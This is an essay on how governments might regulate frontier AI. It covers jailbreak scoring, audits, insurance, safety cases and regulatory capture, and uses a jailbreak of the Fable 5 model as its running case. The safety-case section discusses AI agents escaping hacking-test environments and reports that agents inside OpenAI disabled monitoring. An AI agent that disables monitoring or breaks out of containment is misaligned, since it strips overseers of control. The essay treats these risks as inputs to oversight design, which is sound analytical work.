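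Anthropic then proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria, as part of a framework it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. *Redeploying Fable 5* does not score Amazon's jailbreak, so the ratings below come from applying the criteria to the reported facts.

| Criterion | What raises the score | Likely score on Anthropic's evidence | What would raise it here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The user can do things that existing tools do not allow | Very low, since weaker models found the same flaws | Proof that the jailbreak opened up Mythos-level hacking |
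| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | Low, since it reached a narrow set of tasks | Proof that it worked on other tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes little skill and few attempts | Mixed: Anthropic called the jailbreak simple, but the flaws it found were minor | A working attack on a real target |
| Discoverability | The technique is easy to find or already public | Moderate, since skilled researchers found it within two days | Confirmation that five other companies found it too |

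The result depends on how the scores are combined, which the proposal doesn't specify. Suppose each criterion runs from 0 to 3 and Amazon's jailbreak scores 0, 1, 2 and 2. Adding the scores gives 5 out of 12, which suggests a moderately serious jailbreak, while multiplying them gives zero. Multiplying seems more accurate, because an easy way to get something already available adds no danger. But it also means that a zero for capability gain makes the whole result zero, and in this case the company under scrutiny measured capability gain itself.

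Another weakness of capability gain is that it compares a jailbroken model with whatever else is available, so the same jailbreak will score lower every time public models improve. Each developer could excuse a weak safeguard by pointing to what rival models allow, and the hacking skill available to everyone could keep rising without any single release appearing to cause the increase. A regulator might reasonably want a fixed limit as well, such as a level of attack that no public model may assist, regardless of what other models allow.

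The proposal also does not say what score should make a company withdraw a model, or let a government order it to, which was the question the government faced in June. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one already in use to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin countermeasures immediately. Legislators or an agency would have to set the threshold for withdrawal, and someone other than the developer would have to do the scoring.

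### Incapacity, bad procedure or a quick fix

The episode partly supports the view that government lacks the skill to regulate AI. According to press accounts, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. That is probably impossible, as Amer and colleagues' proof about filters suggests. Axios also reported doubts about how much cybersecurity talent remained in the administration after several departures. Yet the government could draw on the NSA and CAISI, and it eventually accepted an imperfect filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Either officials learned quickly or their original demand was less absolute than reported.

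There is a stronger case that the government acted badly because it had no procedure. Anthropic got a 90-minute deadline and a letter that gave no reasons, and other developers could not tell what would bring the same treatment. In a June 18 letter published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), House members asked the department to explain its legal authority and its "evaluation methodology". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because the powers it cited were never meant for publicly available AI that people use over the internet. Swift (2026) reported in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* that Kessler described the controls as a step toward objective standards for all frontier models, which would mean that the government penalized Anthropic before those standards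 existed.

Many of these critics do not oppose the government's power to block models. Anthropic wants government to be able to block unsafe models under a clear and fair statute. In an August letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), senators wrote that the government "cannot be passive" about such capabilities, but they also criticized the process behind the June order. A statute could have required reasons, a chance to reply and review by a judge. It would not have settled how serious a jailbreak must be unless it also defined that threshold. It would also need to let officials act quickly, because weeks of consultation would be dangerous if the jailbreak really were universal. Congress could allow a suspension of a few days that lapses unless officials produce their evidence.

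The administration's defenders can point out that within 18 days, without a trial or a fine, a company worth $965 billion had changed its product and agreed to closer cooperation. No lawsuit would have worked that fast. But it is unclear how much the new filter improved safety. When the filter blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws, according to Anthropic's own tests. The filter also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often, including work by people trying to secure their systems. If those tests are right, the promises of early access and information may matter more than the filter.

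On the public evidence, bad procedure best explains the episode. The government employed people who could have compared Fable 5 with weaker models, but no rule required officials to ask them, wait for an answer or show it to Anthropic. This still weakens premise 4, because expertise does little good if it doesn't reach the person signing the order.

The NSA's assessment, if it wrote one, could change that judgment. If the agency compared Fable 5 with other models and found that it gave attackers a real advantage, officials had the skill and failed mainly by keeping their reasons secret. If the agency confirmed only that the bypass worked, officials relied on a finding that didn't establish whether Fable 5 helped attackers more than other models do, which looks more like incapacity. CAISI's records would show whether officials ignored expert advice, a fault that hiring more experts would not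 correct. Independent testers could find out what the fix achieved by rerunning Amazon's prompts on Fable 5 with the old and new filters, and on the weaker models.

Sacks denies that Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon had anything to do with the order. His denial would be easier to believe if the government responded the same way to a similar jailbreak in a rival's model.

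## Ways to regulate with less knowledge inside government

In the Fable 5 case, officials had about a day to settle a technical question themselves. Regulators in other industries often avoid this by making the company, an outside auditor or an insurer do most of the technical work. These arrangements are the best reply to the objection that officials know too little about AI. Other industries have used them for decades, with mixed results.

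### Plans that companies write themselves

Under management-based regulation, which Coglianese and Crum compare to a leash, a company's own engineers do most of the thinking. In a cycle called plan-do-check-act, they list what could go wrong, choose precautions, put them into practice, check whether they worked, and revise the plan. A plan for OpenAI's hacking tests, for example, could have listed the routes by which an agent might reach the internet and named the person who had to stop the test if one did. When staff saw agents online in late May, such regulation would have required OpenAI to revise the plan, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

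The regulator has to decide how demanding the plan should be, though it doesn't need to know each model as well as its developer does. Coglianese and Crum suggest that the regulator ask what the company wants its product to achieve and whether that matches the regulator's goals. If a company's systems had already caused trouble, they would demand more of it, such as more frequent monitoring, fuller disclosure of test results or official approval of the plan.

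Lori Bennear's 2007 study covered about 31,000 American factories, some of them in 14 states with laws requiring factories to write pollution prevention plans. Factories under these laws cut their toxic releases by roughly 30 percent more than others did, though the difference faded after about six years. Some of the laws did not require factories to carry out their plans. When managers studied their factories' waste, they may have found savings they had previously missed.

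The second study, by Minor and Parrett (2017), found fewer cases of illness after the FDA made juice producers write safety plans. Under such a plan, a producer identifies the steps, such as heating, where germs could get in or survive, and monitors those steps.

Both industries had a number to check the plan against, which AI mostly lacks. Factories reported their toxic releases by weight. The juice rule requires a treatment that cuts the most resistant dangerous germ at least 100,000-fold, so an inspector can compare a producer's records with a fixed target. No such target exists for how well a laboratory must contain its AI agents, so the results from food and pollution may not fully apply to AI.

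Coglianese and Crum warn that without regular checks, companies may just "go through the motions" when they write their plans. The fading effect in Bennear's study fits that warning, although the factories may also have run out of cheap improvements. Few outsiders had any power to inspect AI companies' early safety frameworks, and the best of these scored 35 percent in the outside assessment described earlier. Even an inspector with modest technical skill could ask a company for an example of something it changed last year because a check had failed, and a company that can't give one probably isn't checking much.

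### Who pays the auditor, and who checks the auditor

A regulator with too few staff to read the plans can have auditors read them, as Illinois will from 2028. *SB 813* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the Illinois scheme. Auditors can see all the material they reasonably need. They must report serious departures from the law, assess the company's internal controls and disclose any conflicts of interest. State officials can read the full report, and the company must publish a summary.

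The developer still hires the auditor, and an auditor who finds too many faults may lose the client. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan measured how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Plants in the Indian state of Gujarat hired their own pollution auditors, who reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59 percent did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors themselves, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution.

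Anthropic has proposed something similar for AI. Its plan, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would fund evaluators with government money or a common pool so that they would not depend on any one developer. Evaluators would read a developer's unredacted risk report and publish their view of whether it was right. Assigning them at random would be harder than in Gujarat, because there are few qualified evaluators and several of the best known already work with developers.

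Auditors need supervision too. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 with accounts its auditor had approved, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of public companies and can punish them. The repeat readings in Gujarat were a cheap way to check auditors, but they worked because two engineers can measure the same smoke and compare results.

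AI auditors often have no agreed measure to apply. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026) argues that AI lacks a written standard and a body of auditors who check each lab against it, and takes accounting as the model. Professional accounting bodies began writing international standards in 1973. In 2001 the standard-setting board separated from the industry that paid for it, and its members gave up their ties to accounting firms. In 2009 public regulators gained a veto over who sits on the board, but no other power over it. It is encouraging that a private body became more independent, but the process took 36 years.

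In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI audits. One creates a state registry of auditors with standards for their independence, and the other sets out how outside organizations can assess AI systems, CIO Dive reported. The assessment scheme is voluntary and begins on January 1, according to Senator McNerney's office.

While legislators were drafting that scheme, the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the seven-member commission then planned, arguing that no seven people could know enough to set standards for every industry that uses AI. That is a fair criticism of a commission for all of AI, but it is weaker against one that covers only frontier developers. The Chamber and other business groups had also opposed the registry bill, partly because AI auditors had no professional standards to follow. Business groups can't reasonably object both to the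 lack of standards and to every body that might write them.

### Private regulators that compete for customers

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes handing more of the regulator's work to private firms. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic. A government would set target outcomes, license several private regulators, and require each AI company to hire one. The private regulator would write the detailed rules, monitor its clients, and be able to fine them. Companies could switch regulators, so the regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. They shouldn't be able to win customers by being lenient, because a regulator that missed the government's targets would lose its licence.

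This arrangement keeps political choices with elected governments. Hadfield and Clark give the example of steamboat boilers, for which the Franklin Institute, a private body, developed safety standards in 1836. Engineers could work out the details because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. But people disagree about what counts as unfair hiring software, and Hadfield and Clark do not want a committee of engineers to decide that.

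The proposal works best where officials can count results. A government can compare the crash rates of self-driving cars under two private regulators, because cars drive millions of miles and some crash every week. Frontier disasters are too rare for this. Suppose one private regulator oversees two labs for five years, and each lab has a 5 percent chance of a serious incident each year. A second regulator, equally busy, is so lax that the chance is 10 percent. The chances of a clean record are:

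- careful regulator: 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60 percent
- lax regulator: 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 35 percent

Even after five years, a clean record would be weak evidence of which regulator was better. The roughly five frontier labs might also be too few customers to sustain several regulators.

Hadfield and Clark partly anticipate the first problem. For the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, they suggest that a group of government experts judge whether a private testing company's methods justify "high confidence" in the model's safety. That is sensible, but government struggles to hire such experts.

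A numerical target is easier to administer but can be easy to game. A Chinese standard that Hadfield and Clark describe requires a chatbot to refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. An official could check these figures without understanding the model. But developers compile the question banks themselves, so a company could choose questions its model already handles well.

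### Google's industry-funded regulator

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a single private body that the industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. It would set safety standards for frontier models. Because it could pay market salaries, it would ease the staffing problem more directly than anything else in this section. Its board would mix independent directors with industry representatives. Labs would hire outside auditors each year to check whether the labs had followed their own safety frameworks. Audits of the models themselves would start once the body had standards to apply.

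The audit terms are less impressive. Auditors would get a predefined set of documents, such as the published descriptions of models known as model cards. Companies could fix problems before an auditor finished the report, and the report would go only to the new body. Confidentiality is useful because a list of unrepaired security flaws would help attackers. Letting companies fix problems first is reasonable if the report still records what was wrong. The limit on documents is harder to defend. The June 27 alert at OpenAI, and the decision to carry on despite it, concerned internal tests and would not have appeared on a model card, whereas an Illinois auditor could ask for the records.

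Google's paper says companies could eventually "be required" to undergo audits of their models, but the announcement by Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, calls the audits "voluntary". In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body. Labs would at first submit models voluntarily for testing at least 30 days before release, and testing could become compulsory once it had proved effective. Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for starting with voluntary testing but wanted a precise timetable for making the system mandatory.

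One of Google's own examples supports Bengio. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation sets rules for the power grid under federal supervision. Those rules were voluntary until after a blackout in August 2003 cut power to some 50 million people. Two years later, Congress provided for binding rules.

Hassabis's model is FINRA, which polices stockbrokers and has a mixed record. According to Kahn, its former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay its fines than to comply. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it labelled none, although the consulting firm SLCG counted at least 13 that it thought qualified. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...* (Steele, 2026) concludes from financial history that such bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

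Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy noted in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the White House considered a body of this kind in July. A draft executive order later circulated inside the administration but stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

### Compulsory insurance

An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has its own reason to find out whether a company is careful. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts more than make up for moral hazard, the drop in care that comes with being insured. An insurer can inspect its customers, charge risky ones more, refuse cover, or pay for safety research that helps all its customers.

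Insurers have sometimes done the opposite, setting premiums too low to win business, and some have encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. Trout expects a broad insurance mandate to work badly for AI and prefers a narrow one, covering only catastrophic harm from a few major developers. Ideally, a single specialized mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, would cover them all. It would have no competitor to undercut it, and every member would benefit from its safety research. The law would also bar developers from using a "pure captive", an insurer owned by the company it insures, because the company would still carry its own risk.

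The worked example from earlier shows why a mutual could help. A company worth $5 billion skipped a $300 million test that would have cut the chance of a $50 billion disaster by 1.5 percentage points. Suppose that company and four rivals form a mutual, and each rival must contribute $4 billion if the company causes the disaster. Together the five now stand to lose $21 billion, so the test is worth:

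0.015 × ($5 billion + 4 × $4 billion) = $315 million

That is slightly more than the test costs, so the rivals have reason to make the company run it, and perhaps to share the cost. Smaller contributions would remove that margin.

American nuclear power has a version of this arrangement. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the industry set up a mutual insurer and a separate body that inspects plants, and the insurer considers the inspectors' ratings when setting premiums. Under federal law, all reactor operators must contribute if one has an accident whose damages exceed its own liability insurance. This gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still keeps its own inspectors at every plant, so the example supports insurance as an addition to public regulation.

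Officials would not have to estimate each model's risk, but they would have to decide how much cover to require and check that the insurer could pay. They would also need to notice if premiums were too low. Because there is no history of AI disasters to compare premiums with, they would have to read the insurer's technical assessments and judge whether they made sense.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The developer has to make the argument, and the regulator looks for flaws in it. A safety case for testing AI agents' hacking abilities might claim that the agents cannot harm outside computers because the test environment has no route to the internet and, if an agent escaped, monitoring would catch it before it did damage. The developer would then supply evidence for each reason, such as the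 results of attempts to break out.

The reviewer's hardest job is to find weaknesses that several safeguards share. Suppose isolation fails in one test in 100 and monitoring misses one escape in 10. If the two failures are unrelated, an escape goes unnoticed in one test in 1,000. But if an agent that can break out can also switch off the monitoring, an escape goes unnoticed in one test in 100. This is a realistic concern, since OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had disabled monitoring. A reviewer who only checked that the document covered both safeguards would miss this shared weakness.

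Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since the early 1990s, after a 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The method can fail, as it did with the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had been a paperwork exercise. The people who prepared it assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they left about 40 percent of the hazards unresolved. An outside adviser was supposed to check the work independently but approved it without examining it properly.

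AI developers don't have aviation's decades-long safety record, but a long run of successful tests could encourage the same complacency. OpenAI has begun to use safety cases for its frontier work, but no American law assigns a regulator to judge them.

### What the aviation regulator could not see

Dario Amodei wants government to regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft, with mandatory testing and the power to block releases. The FAA relies heavily on the companies it regulates. Employees paid by Boeing check much of the company's work on the agency's behalf. This system has worked well for long periods. From February 2009 to January 2025, American airlines flew many aircraft that manufacturers had helped to certify and had no crash that killed large numbers of people.

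The two 737 MAX crashes abroad, in 2018 and 2019, exposed its weakness. Both involved MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down if a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had first designed MCAS for rare high-speed maneuvers, then made it more powerful and extended it to low speeds. A panel of international aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. In 2021, the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a small change to an existing system, and that the FAA did not fully understand MCAS when it delegated more of the approval to Boeing.

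A House committee found in 2020 that important test results had also stayed inside Boeing. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the outcome catastrophic. The plane was certified on the assumption that pilots would react within about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the result, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. Only a few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 such employees.

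An agency can safely delegate routine checks only if it can tell which parts of a design aren't routine. For MCAS, the FAA depended on Boeing to tell it. The agency also failed to act on what it knew. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX might have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

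In December 2020 Congress restricted the FAA's delegation of approvals. The FAA must now check a manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond before it delegates approval of a critical design feature. An AI regulator could apply the same principle by leaving familiar tests to companies and auditors and examining new abilities itself. It would have to do more of the work itself than the FAA does, because new AI models appear far more often than new airliners and often have abilities that no earlier model had.

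### The staff that every design needs

| Design | Who does most of the technical work | A warning sign officials must recognize |
|---|---|---|
| Management-based regulation | The company | A plan that stays the same after a check fails |
| Third-party audit | An outside auditor | An auditor who passes almost everyone |
| Regulatory market | Competing private regulators | Companies moving to the regulator that asks least of them |
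| Industry-funded regulator | The body's own experts and outside auditors | Standards that every member already meets |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | Premiums that do not rise after a serious incident |
| Safety case | The developer | Safeguards that share a weakness |
| Delegated certification | The manufacturer's employees | A major change described as a minor one |

Each design reduces how much technical work government has to do, and some reduce it a lot. Suppose an auditor approves 20 safeguards at a lab, but 5 of them don't work. If officials recheck 6 of the 20 at random, they have an 87 percent chance of picking at least one of the bad ones. They can catch a careless auditor with less than a third of the auditor's work.

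But that assumes officials recognize a bad safeguard when they examine it. If they recognize a bad one only half the time, their chance of catching the auditor falls to 57 percent. If they can't tell a good safeguard from a bad one at all, rechecking all 20 achieves nothing. These designs therefore reduce the number of experts a government needs much more than the skill those experts must have. A unit the size of the EU's 36-person team might be enough to oversee about five frontier labs if outside auditors did most of the work and enough of the unit's members were skilled enough to do the audits themselves.

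## How regulation can do harm: cost, capture and misuse of power

A regulator with plenty of skilled staff could still do more harm than good. Its rules might cost more than they save, the companies it regulates might shape those rules to suit themselves, or officials might use its powers to punish people they dislike. Premise 5 of the case for regulation, that the gain exceeds the cost, has to hold even when the cost includes all three dangers.

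### What earlier rules cost

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits what companies may do with personal data, took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47.2 percent.

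Some of the missing apps would have been valuable, since the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total. Janßen and colleagues explain this with a model in which a developer launches an app if the expected revenue exceeds the cost of making it. The GDPR raised the cost and, by restricting targeted advertising, lowered the revenue. Developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed, so when they drop doubtful projects they also drop some future hits. The researchers estimated that in the long run consumers would lose 32 percent of the value they got from apps. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the law, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app that was already finished.

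These figures have two weaknesses. The law covers any company that handles EU residents' data, wherever it is based, so the researchers had almost no unaffected apps for comparison and relied mainly on the timing of changes. The 32 percent also leaves out the value of better privacy. The surviving apps did become less intrusive, though this partly continued an earlier trend.

The GDPR study's result does not apply well to frontier developers, because they are much richer than app makers. Suppose a safety law costs a developer $20 million a year in staff and audits. That is 4 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold in the state laws, and 0.04 percent for one at $50 billion. No large developer would leave the market over that cost. The study is a better warning about broad laws that reach thousands of small companies, such as the EU's duties for high-risk AI.

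For a frontier developer, delay costs far more than paperwork. If a company with $50 billion in revenue expects a new model to add 10 percent, each month of waiting costs it:

0.10 × $50 billion / 12 ≈ $417 million

That is about 20 times the yearly paperwork cost in the example, and customers also lose a month's use of the model. The cost objection is therefore much stronger against a licence than against a duty to publish or report.

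The closest precedent for a licence comes from medicine. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated the cost of the 1962 law that made American drug makers prove their products worked. More than 40 new drugs a year had appeared in the decade before the law, but only about 16 a year appeared afterwards. Peltzman used the size of the drug market to predict how many would have appeared without the law, and attributed the shortfall to the law. He found little sign that it had kept more useless drugs off the market. He concluded that the law hurt patients as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their medicines would have.

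Other economists disputed Peltzman's statistics, and critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration argued that the supply of medically important drugs had hardly changed. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas made a fairer test by comparing the United States with Britain, which did not then require the same proof. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Much of the decline therefore had other causes, but the American rules seem to have roughly doubled the cost of a new drug.

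Drug makers were large and rich too, so wealth does not protect an industry from the harm of waiting for approval. AI tests take weeks rather than the years needed for clinical trials, but a newer model may replace an AI model within months, while a drug can sell for decades. Even a short wait could therefore use up much of a model's useful life. The possible benefit of regulation also differs, because a useless drug mainly harms the patients who take it, while the frontier laws are meant to prevent disasters that hurt many people besides a model's users. Peltzman's work supports caution about licensing every model, but it cannot settle whether the benefits of licensing would outweigh the harms.

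Italy provides the most direct evidence about AI, though it covers only a few weeks. ChatGPT was unavailable there for most of April 2023 after the data protection authority acted against it. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe, using their public activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. In an initial study of more than 8,000 users, Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more Italians used tools to get around internet blocks. But in a later version with over 36,000 users, less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did less routine work.

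Programmers rely on AI far more now than in 2023, so a similar ban could do greater damage. But they also have many more models to choose from, so losing one product for a few weeks, as Fable 5's users did in June 2026, is much less harmful than losing every frontier model. The Italian studies provide little evidence about the effects of losing them all.

### Fifty sets of rules

American companies often object less to any single law than to the prospect of 50 different ones. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes OpenAI's warning to the White House that a "patchwork" of state rules "risks bogging down innovation". How much 50 laws would cost depends on how different they are. If complying with one law costs *F*, and each further law requires a share *s* of that work again, the total is:

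*F* × (1 + 49*s*)

If each of 50 state laws requires entirely new work, complying with all of them costs 50 times as much as complying with one. If each additional law adds only a tenth as much work, the total is about six times the cost of one. The three existing frontier laws are fairly similar. A company that reports every serious incident within 72 hours, as New York will require, also meets California's ordinary 15-day deadline. Lawyers still have to compare the definitions, and a real contradiction between two states would be expensive however much the laws otherwise overlap. So far, the patchwork is a stronger reason to draft state laws carefully than to oppose them in general.

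Federal pre-emption would spare companies this duplication, but without a federal rule it would leave nothing in place of the state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed such a measure, a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act became law later that year, so the moratorium would probably have blocked the main rules that American frontier developers now face. Pre-emption by a national law with duties at least as strong as the states' would end the duplication without leaving that gap.

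### Competition with China

Many American politicians reject strict rules because they fear losing to China. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" rather than burden developers with European-style regulation. The most reasonable version of this argument is that AI is dangerous, but would be more dangerous if an authoritarian rival had the strongest models and could use them for cyberattacks, weapons and surveillance. American rules would not bind Chinese developers. A country that gives up its lead would also have less influence over any later international agreement.

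Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, replies that the argument needs three assumptions to be true together:

- A burst of unregulated speed produces a lasting lead.
- Safety rules slow development enough to matter.
- Reaching the frontier first makes a country safer, even after counting the risks of getting there carelessly.

Abiri argues that a lead in AI is unlikely to last, citing figures from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of competing models. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese model fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. It fell even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a strong model for about $6 million, though its total development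 costs were probably much higher. Advances spread because researchers change jobs, companies publish their methods, and copying a discovery is easier than making it.

Those figures are old, and they measure which answers people prefer, not skill at hacking or research. At the end of 2026 the best Chinese models are still some months behind the strongest American ones. A lead of a few months is more useful when progress is fast. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found, models with a six-month lead can handle tasks about three times as long. Defenders could use six months to repair software before attackers have equally strong models. Abiri is right that such a lead will not last without continued effort, but it can still be valuable in the meantime.

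How quickly regulation would reduce that lead depends on the kind of delay. A two-week test before each release delays every American model by two weeks, and the delay does not grow if training continues during the test. A rule that slows research itself is more serious because the delay accumulates. Suppose the lead is six months, China keeps its present pace, and American progress slows by a share *s*. The lead would then disappear after 6/*s* months, which is ten years for a slowdown of 5 percent and two years for a slowdown of 25 percent. Chinese developers learn partly from American work, so slower American progress might slow them too and make the lead last longer.

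Abiri's case that rules cause little delay is less convincing. He argues, largely from research on environmental regulation, that clear rules reduce uncertainty, attract investment and can encourage invention. But the GDPR study found substantial harm, so the effect must vary with the rule and the industry. Abiri is more convincing on China's own rules. In 2023 Beijing dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, but it kept security assessments, algorithm registration and strict content controls. Chinese developers also work under regulation, though much of it protects the Communist Party's control rather than public safety.

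The third assumption fails for at least some rules. A duty to protect model weights from theft makes it harder for a rival to catch up, so it can preserve an American lead even if it causes some delay. A duty to contain agents during tests protects American companies and agencies from attack, whatever China does. The China argument is strongest against a long pause or a slow licensing system, and it gives little reason to oppose rules on security or incident reporting.

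### How an industry can shape its own rules

Regulation can also fail because the regulated companies gain control of it. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which concludes that in general "regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for the industry's benefit (quoted in Dickinson). Stigler argued that this happens because companies have a great deal at stake in a rule, while each member of the public has very little. Suppose a rule lets five companies overcharge the public by $1 billion a year. Each company gains $200 million, enough to justify a large lobbying budget. Each American loses about $3, too little for most people to bother writing to Congress.

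American airlines are the usual example of regulatory capture. From 1938 to 1978 a federal board controlled fares and routes, and in that time it did not admit a single new major airline. The capture was real but not permanent, since Congress then ended those controls even though most of the airlines wanted to keep them.

Companies can capture a regulator without bribery. Carvão and colleagues list three ways: an agency may depend on the industry's expertise, officials may move between government and company jobs, or companies may decide which problems the government discusses. AI regulation is exposed to all three, because much of the expertise is inside the companies, governments recruit from them, and a legislator without technical staff may welcome a finished draft from a company. Dickinson expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to restrain them, and argues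 that laws written for AI will entrench those companies.

Some rules are more likely than others to protect large companies from competition. A licence that costs every applicant the same amount protects companies that can afford it from newcomers that cannot. The existing state laws put their heaviest duties on the largest developers, so they are a poor way to keep small rivals out. Large developers trying to capture those laws would more likely seek weak standards, friendly auditors or exemptions.

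### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft is a useful test of the theory because Anthropic has long presented itself as the developer most willing to accept strict rules. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

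Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main House bill. He argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now, and could discourage Congress from passing something stronger later. The first claim depends on whether the draft's narrow power to block models would replace existing powers, such as the export controls that officials used against Fable 5 in June, or add to them. Blocking a model would become harder only if the new power replaced them.

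Several terms do favor the companies. Anthropic's draft takes its damage figures from California's SB 53, but uses them to determine when the government may intervene rather than what a developer must plan for and disclose. It also requires the danger to be imminent. The 72 hours begin only when the assessment ends, so an evaluator who found something alarming on the first day could wait weeks before reporting it.

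The draft also lets developers pay their own evaluators, provided the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". That clause forbids a bonus for a good report, but it does not stop a developer from hiring a more lenient evaluator the next year. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests that this pressure to please the client matters a great deal. Anthropic's own public proposal to pay evaluators from government money or a common fund was better.

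Anthropic defended the bill as a version of policies it had promoted openly since June. Anthony Cimino, who leads its work with the federal government, said a few congressional offices had wanted to see those ideas as legislation. He added that the text left out some things Anthropic would like to pass. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes and rejects this defense, arguing that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would accept. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic admitted the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

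Cimino's explanation is plausible, but it also describes agenda-setting. Congressional offices asked a company for text because it had people who could write it, and whoever writes the first version decides what everyone else has to argue about. Still, this was an attempt to influence Congress rather than capture, since Congress has not adopted the draft and critics won a promise of changes within days of the leak. The period before the leak is more worrying, because outsiders could not object to a bill they had never seen. Requiring congressional offices to publish any bill text they receive from a company would help, and would require no knowledge of AI.

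### Election money and what a company's support proves

AI companies and their investors also try to influence who sits in Congress. Leading the Future, a campaign group that favors light national rules, raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. One of its early targets in the 2026 elections was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Some advertisements against Bores attacked his earlier job at the data company Palantir instead of his AI law. Such a campaign can deter other legislators from regulating AI without making regulation an issue for voters.

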